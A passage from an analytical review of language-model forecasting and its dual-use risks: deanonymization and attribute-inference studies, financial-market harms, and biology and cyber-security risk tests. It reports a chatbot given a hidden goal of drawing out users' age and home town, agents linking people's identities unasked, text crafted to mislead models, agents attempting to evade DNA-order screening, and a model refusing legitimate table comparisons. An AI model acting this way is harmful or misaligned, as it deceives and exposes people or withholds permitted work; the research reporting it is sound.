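| Search and the market price | 0.075 |
| No model, market price alone | 0.096 |

A model given the market price but no search made less accurate forecasts than the price itself. A tester who saw only that model's score of 0.103 might credit it with skill that belonged to the market's traders. With search, the model's forecasts were more accurate than the price.

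CivWorldBench shows that outside knowledge also matters when there is no news to search. On its combined scale, where 100 is the estimated best possible performance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28 by itself and 51 with a manual of the game's rules and of patterns from other games, a program for calculations, and a procedure for working through the questions. This 23-point gain is larger than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and any other model in the main comparison except the two weakest.

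A model's score on its own can also understate its contribution, because a less accurate forecast may still contain information that a better one lacks. Suppose a market puts ten questions at 50% each and five turn out yes, for a score of 0.25. A model answers either 0% or 100% each time and is right on seven questions, which gives it a worse score of 0.30. Moving the market's forecasts 40% of the way toward the model's turns them into 30% or 70%, which score 0.21, better than either alone.

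Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general rule. Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0), and let E mean the average over many questions. If d = f − g is the disagreement and e = g − y is the existing forecast's error, then the best combination is

g + λ × d, with λ = −E[d × e] / E[d²]

and it lowers the Brier score by E[d × e]² / E[d²]. In the example, E[d × e] is −0.10 and E[d²] is 0.25, so λ is 0.4 and the gain is 0.04. The model helps if its disagreements tend to point away from the existing forecast's errors, even if it is less accurate overall.

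Four models from the gpt-oss and Llama families, without search access, answered 4,974 questions that already had forecasts from prediction markets, groups of human forecasters or, for about a tenth of the questions, statistical models. The best language model's Brier score was 24.9% higher (worse) than that of the existing forecasts, but combining all the sources gave a score 3.35% lower than the existing forecasts alone. The models helped more on questions where fewer people had contributed to the existing forecast. Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered roughly halved the value of its contribution, probably because its answer then moved toward that forecast and was less independent.

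### Where more capable models forecast worse

Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models do not do better at forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing or fall, such as infections, house prices in a bubble, or consumer prices during hyperinflation. If one general ability drove all forecasting, more capable models should do better on these questions too.

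Models were asked for five points on a range of outcomes, from a low value that the result should exceed 90% of the time to a high value that it should exceed only 10% of the time. These ranges were scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Lower scores are again better.

How two models compare can depend on the score used. Suppose both put the chance of more than 1,000 weekly cases of a disease at 30%, and the actual number is 400. Both then have a Brier score of 0.09 at that threshold. But if one model's high-end forecast is 3,000 cases and the other's is 100,000, CRPS penalizes the second model much more heavily.

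In the Freeciv worlds, more capable models tended to give better ranges for 30 turns ahead but worse ranges for 210 turns ahead. The correlation between the Epoch index and accuracy was 0.67 across 28 models at 30 turns, and −0.42 at 210 turns. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, scored with the Brier score (correlation 0.45). Their 210-turn ranges were worse mainly because of the high end. They detected the growth and raised their high values to match it, but left their low values about the same, so the high values were far too high when the growth ended.

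To find out what triggers the effect, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced them. They gave the models only the numbers from the growth phase. More capable models did worse (correlation −0.62). When the numbers instead grew linearly before a similar fall, more capable models did better (correlation 0.61), so a sudden fall isn't enough by itself to cause the reversal.

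In a comparison of four versions of Llama 3.1, larger size and post-training (the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions) each made forecasts of collapsing growth worse. Models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters were each tested before and after post-training. At the longest horizon, post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the collapsing series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Because all four versions belong to one family, the result doesn't depend on comparing models from different companies and years.

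The pattern also appears in real data:

| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy at long horizons |
|---|---|
| US house prices from 2006, 19 cities | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | −0.59 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | −0.54 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |

The researchers chose the first three data sets because they knew the growth had broken, so these results can't show how often models would fail this way in ordinary use. The measles data are better evidence because the researchers included every usable season before the vaccine. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (0.64). The reversal appeared only at longer horizons, and its margin of error nearly includes zero. The researchers found no reversal for influenza, which rises less steeply.

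Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. When the researchers named the country and the start date, the correlation for COVID-19 rose from −0.49 to 0.39. The models may have used their understanding of epidemics, or they may have recalled how the pandemic went in that country. Naming the hyperinflations made no difference, though the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. In one forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

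The ability to recognize a growth pattern seems to carry over between games, epidemics and prices, but it makes forecasts worse in all three when the pattern breaks. The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, so later models may behave differently.

Models also have trouble predicting the effects of a change. ForecastBench-Sim includes questions about what would happen if a civilization switched to a republic or received 500 gold, and the researchers check the answers by making that change in a saved game. The extra information improved the forecasts of all nine models tested. But in a small check with Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was 0.169 for ordinary forecasts and a worse 0.360 for forecasts about the switch to a republic. When the researchers added a condition that changed nothing, the score was 0.165, so adding a condition to the question didn't itself make the forecasts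 worse.

CivWorldBench tested eleven kinds of change. In its main setting, always predicting "no effect" gave better estimates of effect size than any of the eleven models did. Most models predicted the direction of the effect correctly more often than chance, with accuracy between 43% and 65%, but their predictions shifted about as much for trivial changes as for important ones. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities in this setting but among the weakest at predicting the direction of an effect, which suggests that a model can extend a trend well without capturing what drives it.

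Simple statistical methods still outperform language models in some cases. When CivWorldBench showed models only what one civilization could see, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Ultra forecast quantities less accurately than a rule that extended the recent trend. The statistical method ARIMA also outperformed the trading program FinMem on Microsoft shares. Both cases involve weaker or older models.

### Does training on forecasting improve other tasks?

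A training experiment can provide evidence about whether skill carries over that correlations cannot. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to forecast news events. One language model turned about 248,000 news articles into questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Another removed bad questions and any wording that revealed the answer, which left about 52,000 questions. The cleaning mattered because over 40% of the questions selected for the final set had at first contained the answer, and training on uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting.

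The model gave an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. It then received a reward, a number that the training process tries to increase:

- for a correct answer, 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²]
- for a wrong answer, −q²

A correct answer with q = 0.3 therefore earns 1.51, and a wrong one loses 0.09. Both parts of the reward mattered. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model's probabilities became so unreliable that it would have scored better by giving every answer zero probability. When they left out the extra point for a correct answer, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a correct guess at low confidence earned little. With the full reward, it did so on about 4%.

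The researchers tested the model on 302 questions from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets they had not used in training. It gave better probabilities than gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 15 times as many parameters, and more correct answers than Qwen3-235B. All the models received extracts from news published at least a month before the event. The training therefore improved forecasts about new events from new sources. It also made the model's long-range forecasts more consistent with each other.

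Skill carried over less well between question formats. Training only on open-ended questions, which ask for a name or a place, did not improve the model's answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The final version was also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions. Since training on one format of forecasting question didn't help with another, forecasting practice alone seems unlikely to make the model much better at something as different as identifying an author.

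Training did improve the model's calibration on tests of other subjects: SimpleQA, which covers factual knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which cover science and other academic subjects. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, for example, about 70% of them are right. Chandak and colleagues suggest using this calibration to reduce false statements by having the model say "I do not know" when its confidence is very low.

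A model's calibration can improve without any gain in knowledge. If a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right half the time, it can become better calibrated just by lowering its confidence on everything. It may have learned from the training only that its forecasts, like its answers to hard exam questions, are often wrong. Distinguishing the answers that are likely to be right would be a more useful skill. Researchers could test for it by checking whether the trained model gives its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones more often than the original model did.

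## What harm can the same skills do?

It matters less whether forecasting skill carries over to a harmful task when researchers can test that task directly. They have done this for inference about people, in which a model uses someone's posts to work out facts they did not mean to reveal, sometimes including their name.

### Inferring facts about a person

Attribute inference means working out a personal attribute, such as age, income or home town, from ordinary text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of how well language models do this. In one example, a forum user complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this maneuver. It had to pick out the term, recall where people use it and draw the conclusion, much as the analyst did in the first steps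 of the Halden example.

The researchers collected 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016. They read the comments and labeled eight attributes of the users wherever they could. Nine models then guessed the same attributes. With one guess, GPT-4 was right on 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were reasonably sure of, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. With three guesses, it was right on 95.2%. Labeling took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimate that a model does the work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost.

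The labels are careful readers' judgments, so the 85.5% measures agreement with those readers. They could also see which forum each comment came from. An attribute that no reader could infer has no label, so the test can't show whether models can infer attributes that people miss. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to mention personal details, so accuracy on a typical account could be lower.

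A further experiment helps separate extraction from inference. The researchers ran the comments through a commercial anonymization tool that replaces names, places, dates and numbers with asterisks, and tested GPT-4 again on the five attributes the tool is meant to hide. The readers had graded each label's difficulty from 1 to 5.

| Difficulty for human readers | GPT-4, original text | GPT-4, anonymized text |
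|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The easiest comments often state the attribute outright, so removing those words roughly halved GPT-4's accuracy. At level 3, where readers had to reason from indirect clues, the tool lowered accuracy by only 14 points. Level 4 comments usually require looking something up, such as a local drink, and the tool often removes the name needed for the search. The level 5 percentages are consistent with a sample of just 13 labels, which would make the drop there a single label. Across all levels, GPT-4 still inferred the right location about 55% of the time after the tool had removed every place name it detected. GPT-4o similarly recognized companies in masked earnings calls.

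A chatbot can also ask for the clues it needs. Staab and colleagues gave one copy of GPT-4 the hidden task of finding out a user's age, sex and home town during friendly conversation. Other copies played the users and were told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot correctly inferred 59.2% of the facts. Real people might reveal more or less than these simulated users did.

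Later systems infer far more than eight attributes. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system that produced an average of 86 attributes for each Reddit user it examined.

Knowing a few of a person's attributes may not be enough to identify them. According to the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney, ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out 87% of people in the United States. But a model that infers that someone is a woman in her early thirties in Melbourne has inferred neither her date of birth nor her neighborhood. Errors also add up. If a model is right about each attribute 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets five attributes all right only 44% of the time.

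Some harmful searches need hardly any inference. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish inferring attributes from aggregating facts that are already public. In their example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment inside a web page's code. Such facts are often the answers to security questions for recovering a password. Mireshghallah and Li also classified 1,322 papers on privacy and machine learning from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. Fewer than 8% dealt with inference, aggregation or leaks through AI agents.

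### Naming anonymous writers

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested the whole process of identifying people by name from their anonymous posts. They measured recall, the share of identifiable people whom a system names correctly, and precision, the share of its answers that are right. A system can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall.

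One study used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities could be verified. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person from the summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

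The researchers could not tell how much a web search engine contributed to the results of that test, so they ran a second test without one. They gave a system 987 LinkedIn profiles and asked it to find each person's Hacker News account among about 89,000. The system first ranked accounts by how similar in meaning they were to the LinkedIn profile. In the full version, language models then compared the most likely candidates and either chose one or declined to answer.

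The baseline was a version of the Netflix Prize attack. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov showed they could match anonymous movie ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb, because few people rate the same unusual films on similar dates. Lermen and colleagues adapted the method to match people by employer, school, city and programming language.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
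|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix Prize method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ranking by similarity only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Ranking, then comparison by language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that reasoning matters here. Similarity alone seldom distinguished the right person from others with similar careers. Comparing the candidates raised recall at 99% precision about tenfold. When the researchers had the final model reason for less time, recall at that precision fell to 36.0%.

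The comparison with the Netflix method is less informative, since its inventors designed it for movie ratings, not careers. A test on Reddit movie forums is fairer, because both methods used the same films, estimated ratings and dates. In that test, the language models raised recall at 99% precision from 0% to only 2.8%. Recall rose sharply with the number of films a user had mentioned in both sets of posts. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for users with one such film and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

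In a third test, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and had the system match the parts. It matched about a third of users at 99% precision.

### How often would a real accusation be right?

In the tests above, every person had a match somewhere among the candidates. Someone who tries to unmask a real account often can't know that. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens to precision when only a share π of the people have a match:

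precision = π × T / [π × T + π × W + (1 − π) × F]

Here T is the recall, W is the share of people with a match whom the system names wrongly, and F is the share of people without a match whom it names anyway. Consider a hypothetical system with T at 50% and both W and F at 5%. If everyone has a match, its precision is 91%. If one person in a hundred has a match, its precision falls to 9%, so ten of every eleven names it gives are wrong.

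The researchers estimate that their system would do far better than this. They calculate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, it would still find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. That would require F to be below one in a million. They tested about 5,000 people without a match, so the smallest error rate above zero they could have observed was one in 5,000. The estimate must therefore rest on the system making no such errors in the test. Zero errors in 5,000 cases is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.06%, which would reduce the precision to about 1.5%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate varies a lot when matches are rare.

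If a system wrongly names someone as the author of an abusive or dissident account, that person may face the same harassment or arrest as the real author.

As the researchers point out, the recall figures are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous, because the Hacker News users in the study had chosen to publish their identities. Memorization may also have helped, because the models' training data probably included Hacker News and Reddit. The researchers reply that longer reasoning improved the results, which suggests that the models did more than recall. This is fairly weak evidence, because in the forecasting study with simulated ignorance, the models that reasoned at length still benefited most from what they remembered. Although memorization can make a financial forecasting score worthless, a model that remembers a person's name exposes her as much as one that infers it.

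The researchers also tested the agent on people whose names had actually been withheld. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 of these interviews and named 11. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine to be correct, but could not confirm them with certainty.

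Lermen and colleagues list possible misuses, including governments unmasking dissidents, companies linking forum posts to customers, and fraudsters tailoring scams. These misuses are projections, but their experiments establish that models can unmask people cheaply. They note that a skilled investigator would spot the same clues, so models mainly lower the cost. At $1 to $4 each, 10,000 attempts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. If an investigator needed three hours per person at $50 an hour, the same work would cost $1.5 million.

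### Linking people when nobody asked

In March 2026, Ko, Jeong and colleagues returned to the original Netflix data in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They drew 1,000 users at random and gave an agent a few of one user's ratings, with some scores changed by a star and the dates shifted by up to 21 days. The agent had to find that user among the 1,000. With eight ratings, both the agents and the classical method were right at least 97% of the time.

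The methods differed more when the agent had only two ratings. According to the abstract, agents then "reconstruct 79.2% of identities", compared with 56.0% for the classical method, but the 79.2% is GPT-5's result. Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3%, below the classical method, and its results varied widely between samples. The 56.0% comes from a version of the classical method that accepted dates up to 14 days apart, although the researchers had shifted dates by up to 21 days. With a 21-day limit, the classical method scored 60.2%, so GPT-5's lead was about 19 points. The agents could also write and run programs, so the test may partly measure whether a model can devise a matching program by itself, an ability that would still help someone who could not write one.

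Ko and colleagues then built a benchmark called InferLink to test when agents link records. Each case has two small tables of ten invented people, one with names or customer numbers and one without. Exactly one person appears in both. The researchers kept the tables the same and changed only the request. The results table shows how often each model identified that person.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
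|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis of the data | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The first row is the most surprising, because the user had not asked the model to identify anyone. In one case, the user asked whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Matching the rows is a natural way to start, since the researchers chose tasks that need both tables, but it wasn't necessary. GPT-5 completed 87% of these tasks while identifying someone in only 13%. The model that was worse at the Netflix task with two ratings linked people most readily here. How well a model can identify people is evidently different from how readily it does so, and a single score cannot measure both.

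An instruction to protect privacy reduced linking to 7% or less in every case except one, in which o4-mini still found the particular person 20% of the time. The instruction also led models to complete fewer tasks when the user named a person. GPT-5's completion rate fell only from 87% to 82%, but Claude 4.5's fell from 99% to 45%, partly because Claude also refused legitimate comparisons of the two tables.

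Tables of ten people are much easier to search than the internet, so these percentages don't show how often agents expose people in practice. Ko and colleagues' tests on real data are closer to practice, but they have no clear denominator for calculating a rate. From the search histories AOL released in 2006, the researchers picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent with web access identified ten of the people. The agent identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations.

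### Using the same skill for protection

A model that can spot clues to a writer's personal attributes can also help the writer remove them. People are bad at both on their own. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 people in the United States read short texts and judged which personal attributes a model could infer. They did little better than chance. When they knew which attribute was at risk and rewrote the text to hide it, they succeeded in 28% of cases, less often than ChatGPT. Most people paraphrased, which worked worst because a paraphrase usually keeps the clue. Making a detail more general or ambiguous worked better.

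Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. One model guesses an attribute and identifies the words that led to its guess, and another rewrites those parts. On invented comments, this reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27%. An earlier study they cite found that GPT-4 was still right 56% of the time after a commercial tool had masked such comments. An earlier rewriting method did about as well as theirs on these comments (26%) but worse on a second set of invented profiles (42% against 34%).

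Some of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing. Against a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, rewriting cut accuracy on location from 74% to 7%, but accuracy on sex only from 79% to 53%, close to a coin toss. A defense can't lower accuracy on a two-way choice much further unless the model refuses to answer or is misled.

Yan and colleagues also tried adding a short string of text to a post to make a model decline to guess. The string alone reduced accuracy to below 7% on several open models. But finding such a string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, and an attacker can use a different model or delete the string. An attacker can also try every new model on old posts, which the defender had to protect before posting them.

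Organizations can use the attack to test data before they publish it, and Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers do this by checking whether agents can identify anyone in a data set. The published interviews show why this would be useful.

### How the task compares with financial prediction

Both tasks start with public text and require a model to combine clues that reveal little separately. Lehner and Lopez-Lira's outlook scores may draw on thousands of articles about a company, and a deanonymization system on hundreds of comments by one person. In both cases, the model fills gaps with background knowledge, such as what happens to a takeover target or where drivers make hook turns.

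Identifying an anonymous writer differs from financial forecasting in the last step. A forecaster must work out what other investors already expect, which is the part of the Halden example with the least evidence behind it. Who wrote an anonymous post doesn't depend on what anyone else believes. Competition also reduces the value of a correct forecast, because prices move once enough traders act on it, but anonymous writers don't become harder to identify as more people learn how to do it.

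Trading and unmasking accounts also differ in feedback. A trader sees within a day whether the price rose and can correct her method over thousands of trades. Someone who unmasks accounts may never learn which guesses were right, because the people named have good reason not to confirm them. The skill is therefore harder to improve through practice, and false accusations are harder to notice.

Companies publish accounts and announcements for investors to read, and regulators require much of this, but people who write about their commute don't intend it as a disclosure. The harm from identifying someone can also be far more serious than a trading loss. If a saver sells $5,000 of shares at the opening price and the price then rises by 0.34%, the average daily drift that GPT-4's portfolio captured, she misses out on $17. A person whose name is linked to years of posts about her health or her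 employer can lose her job or her safety, and she can't undo the link.

None of these privacy studies gave its models a financial task, so they can't show whether the models that are good at one are good at the other. Three models do appear both in Staab and colleagues' study and in Lopez-Lira and Tang's:

| Model | Personal attributes correct | Hit rate by day, initial reaction | Sharpe ratio, drift |
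|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.5% | 93% | 2.97 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66% | 86% | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 66% | −0.43 |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, but two unrelated rankings of three models would agree one time in six. General capability would also predict this order, so the match isn't evidence that the two tasks share a specific skill. FinBERT had a 90% hit rate on the initial reaction, but it only labels the tone of financial text and could not name a city or a person, so a high score on headlines doesn't imply an ability to identify people. A proper test would give both tasks to at least twenty models and check whether their scores still correlate after accounting for general capability.

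### Harm within financial markets

Financial authorities have mostly discussed harm from AI in markets as a possibility. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft advice for banks, insurers and investment firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The advice draws on surveys by authorities, including the Bank of England, and on guidance from bodies such as IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators. The Board warns in the introduction that AI "may also amplify or introduce risks", for example because firms can't fully explain how some models reach their answers.

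According to the Financial Stability Board, large or sophisticated trading firms and asset managers are among the most advanced users of AI, and current uses in capital markets include reading the sentiment of news and forecasting volatility. Access to forecasts may therefore be unequal. The models themselves are widely available, and anyone could have given GPT-4 the headlines that Lopez-Lira and Tang used. But only traders with very low costs could have kept the profit, and Bridgewater's forecasting system searched the firm's own collection of news. Large firms' advantage seems to come more from speed, lower costs and data than from the language model.

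A second concern is that many traders may rely on the same model and make the same mistake. Suppose N traders each estimate a share's value, their errors have standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two traders have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of their average error is

σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ) / N]

If 100 traders make independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the errors largely cancel out, and the error in their average estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1σ. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, that figure is 0.71σ, and adding more traders barely reduces it. A price that reflects the average opinion would then be about seven times less accurate, even though each trader is as accurate as before.

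Some evidence suggests that investors depend on shared models. Cheng and colleagues' results from ChatGPT outages suggest that many investors were using it, and the models in Wang's replays tended to buy the same kind of stock. But the six models in Cheng and colleagues' study often disagreed about the coming week, and Alpha Arena's contestants traded very differently under the same instructions. None of these studies shows that shared models have caused a crash or pushed stock prices far from what companies are worth. The outages do show that a fault at one provider can affect trading, and the Financial Stability Board advises firms to manage the risks of relying on a small number of AI suppliers.

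Manipulation is also mostly a projected harm. If trading programs read the news, someone could write text to mislead them, such as an announcement of bad news that a model rates as good. Yan and colleagues' defense suggests that this is technically possible. To protect a post's writer, they added text that led the model Qwen2.5 to infer the wrong attribute, cutting its accuracy from 58% to 10%. They did not test financial news. A manipulator would also have to mislead several different models, make enough to cover trading costs, and avoid detection. Exchanges and regulators can use the same technology to look for suspicious patterns, and the Financial Stability Board lists market surveillance among its current uses.

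The harm most closely related to deanonymization is inferring facts that a company has not disclosed. Suppose Halden Medical plans to close a factory. It has stopped advertising jobs there, a supplier has mentioned a lost customer, and an anonymous forum user has complained that his shift is ending. None of these facts reveals the plan on its own, but a model might infer it by combining them. If the model also figures out where the forum user works, his complaint becomes much stronger evidence, and the company can more easily identify and dismiss him. Lehner and Lopez-Lira's results suggest that models can draw useful conclusions from scattered public text about companies, though nobody has shown that they can uncover a specific secret this way.

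Whether such inference is harmful depends on whose interests count. Analysts have long tried to work out what companies are doing, and investors benefit when share prices reflect the truth sooner. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's theoretical example, anyone who sells before the price has fully adjusted to good news gets too little, and this loss disappears once every trader uses a program that reads the news correctly. The returns to their strategy have shrunk, which is consistent with prices adjusting faster but could have other explanations. Banks and payment companies also use AI to detect fraud and check customers' identities, and some told the Financial Stability Board that the identity checks have become faster and more accurate.

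However, the improvement in prices and the risk of shared errors have the same cause. If everyone in the example relied on a program that predicted a 5% rise from news that justified only 3%, the price would overshoot by two percentage points, because no one would read the news differently and sell.

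## Do test scores predict risk in biology and cyber security?

Researchers have tested dangerous skills most directly in biology and cyber security, so in these fields we can compare scores from easy-to-run tests with evidence closer to real harm.

Knowledge questions are the easiest evidence to collect, and they test whether a model can supply facts that an attacker would need. Prediction tests require a model to predict how an experiment will turn out. Computer-based tasks require it to produce something that works, such as a program that exploits a software flaw. Trials measure uplift by comparing novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet. Records of real use are the most direct evidence of harm, but they exist only after something has happened.

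### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each item pairs a real abstract with a version altered to report a substantially different result. On 200 such pairs, the models picked the real version 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. The human figure rose to only 66.2% when limited to answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on an item.

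The researchers inferred each model's choice instead of asking for it. They measured how predictable each version's wording was, given what the model had learned about which words follow which, and counted the more predictable version as its choice. Accuracy fell sharply when they gave the models only the altered passage, without the background and method, so the models had been using the rest of the abstract.

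Luo and colleagues also checked for memorization. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, which is some evidence against it. They also looked for text that is hard to compress but easy for a model to predict, such as the much-copied Gettysburg Address, and found no sign of this in BrainBench. But this second check might have missed memorized abstracts, because for models whose training data is known, it gave similar results for articles inside and outside that data.

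Two other results make BrainBench a poor measure of risk. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, so the score barely separates weak models from strong ones. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well. A model can evidently pick the real abstract by learning statistical patterns that no scientist would recognize as an argument.

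Scores were much lower on *SciPredict* (2026), a set of 405 tasks from recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Some leading models beat the human participants, but accuracy was only about 20%, regardless of how confident the models were. On BrainBench, by contrast, confident answers were more often right. In both science and misuse, a prediction can replace an experiment only if its user knows when to trust it. Someone who can't tell which fifth of the answers are right still has to do the laboratory work.

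*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two AI research ideas would score higher on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing, even with access to related papers. GPT-4.1, with extra training on the task and a program that retrieved papers, was right 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64.4% and easily beat 25 human experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes similar training for models with only 8 billion parameters, on 11,488 pairs of ideas. The skill came from a modest amount of training rather than from general capability, so a low score for a model without that training is weak evidence that nobody could make it predict well.

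The most recent of these tests, *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), hides experimental outcomes until an AI agent has committed to a prediction. Safety refusals cut short most of the runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, usually when a task involved chemistry, biology or medicine. Only 28 tasks have results for all thirteen model configurations, compared with 94 when these two are excluded. The safeguards on these models evidently flag some scientific prediction as potentially dangerous, so we know least about predictions in the fields most relevant to biological risk.

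### Knowledge questions and general capability

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone cause harm with biology, chemistry or hacking. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely WMDP scores follow general capability. It also warned that developers can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress when a "safety" benchmark mostly measures capability.

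They gave 26 chat models twelve standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and medicine, and reduced the results to one general score per model, much like the common factor described earlier. The models' ranking on this score correlated with their ranking on hazardous knowledge at 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cyber security. (The published figures have minus signs because the researchers reversed the WMDP scale, so that less hazardous knowledge counts as a better score.)

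These correlations are about the same as an ordinary test's. The general score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the twelve standard tests, so a typical one correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. By this measure, a test of hazardous biology ranks models much as a test of harmless subjects does.

Direct tests of hazardous knowledge are still useful because general scores don't always predict it. If a developer removed dangerous biology from a model's training data, the model's general score would hardly change, and only a direct test would show that its hazardous knowledge had dropped. A direct test would also be needed to reveal the hazardous knowledge of a small model trained on little but virology.

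### From knowing to doing

A model that can answer questions about hacking may be unable to hack anything. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the same models' scores on four sets of cyber security questions and on 40 professional-level hacking challenges, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The five configurations in the table have almost the same score on CyberMetric, one of the question sets. The third column gives their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

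| Model | CyberMetric (cyber knowledge) | GPQA Diamond (science) | Hacking challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.8% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.8% | 54.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 88.8% | 53.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 88.4% | 68.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8% | 73.2% | 20.0% |

The science questions, which have nothing to do with hacking, separate these models better than the cyber questions do. The pattern holds across all 21 configurations. Published scores on the four sets of cyber questions have rank correlations of 0.63, 0.73, 0.80 and 0.85 with results on the hacking challenges. The correlation is 0.86 for both GPQA Diamond and GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks such as web research. The difference between 0.85 and 0.86 means nothing with so few models, many of them from the same families. But a test that doesn't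 mention hacking can rank models on hacking better than one that does.

One reason is that the cyber questions had become so easy that they no longer distinguished good models from each other. Another is that the challenges require a model to plan, try something, read the result and adjust. The clearest example is Qwen3 32B, which scored slightly lower on CyberMetric with reasoning turned on but solved seven challenges instead of two. Each configuration attempted each challenge in only one run, so a difference of one or two challenges could be luck.

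Shanghai AI Lab plots overall capability against success at hacking and concludes that risk appears only above a certain level of capability. Half of its capability score comes from the cyber questions, so the relationship is partly circular. The apparent threshold also depends on how hard the hacking challenges are, since easier ones would have shown measurable success in weaker models.

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave agents three computer-based biology tasks: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together, getting an order past the checks that DNA suppliers use, and writing a program for a laboratory robot. They tested eight models ten times on each task. They also paid biologists with programming experience $200 per task to attempt the same work in up to five hours without AI. The experts' average scores were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Some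 of their errors were in the programming rather than the biology.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on fragment design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot task. The models did worst on evading the checks, for which no published method exists. Liu and colleagues infer that the models apply known methods well but are weaker at inventing new ones.

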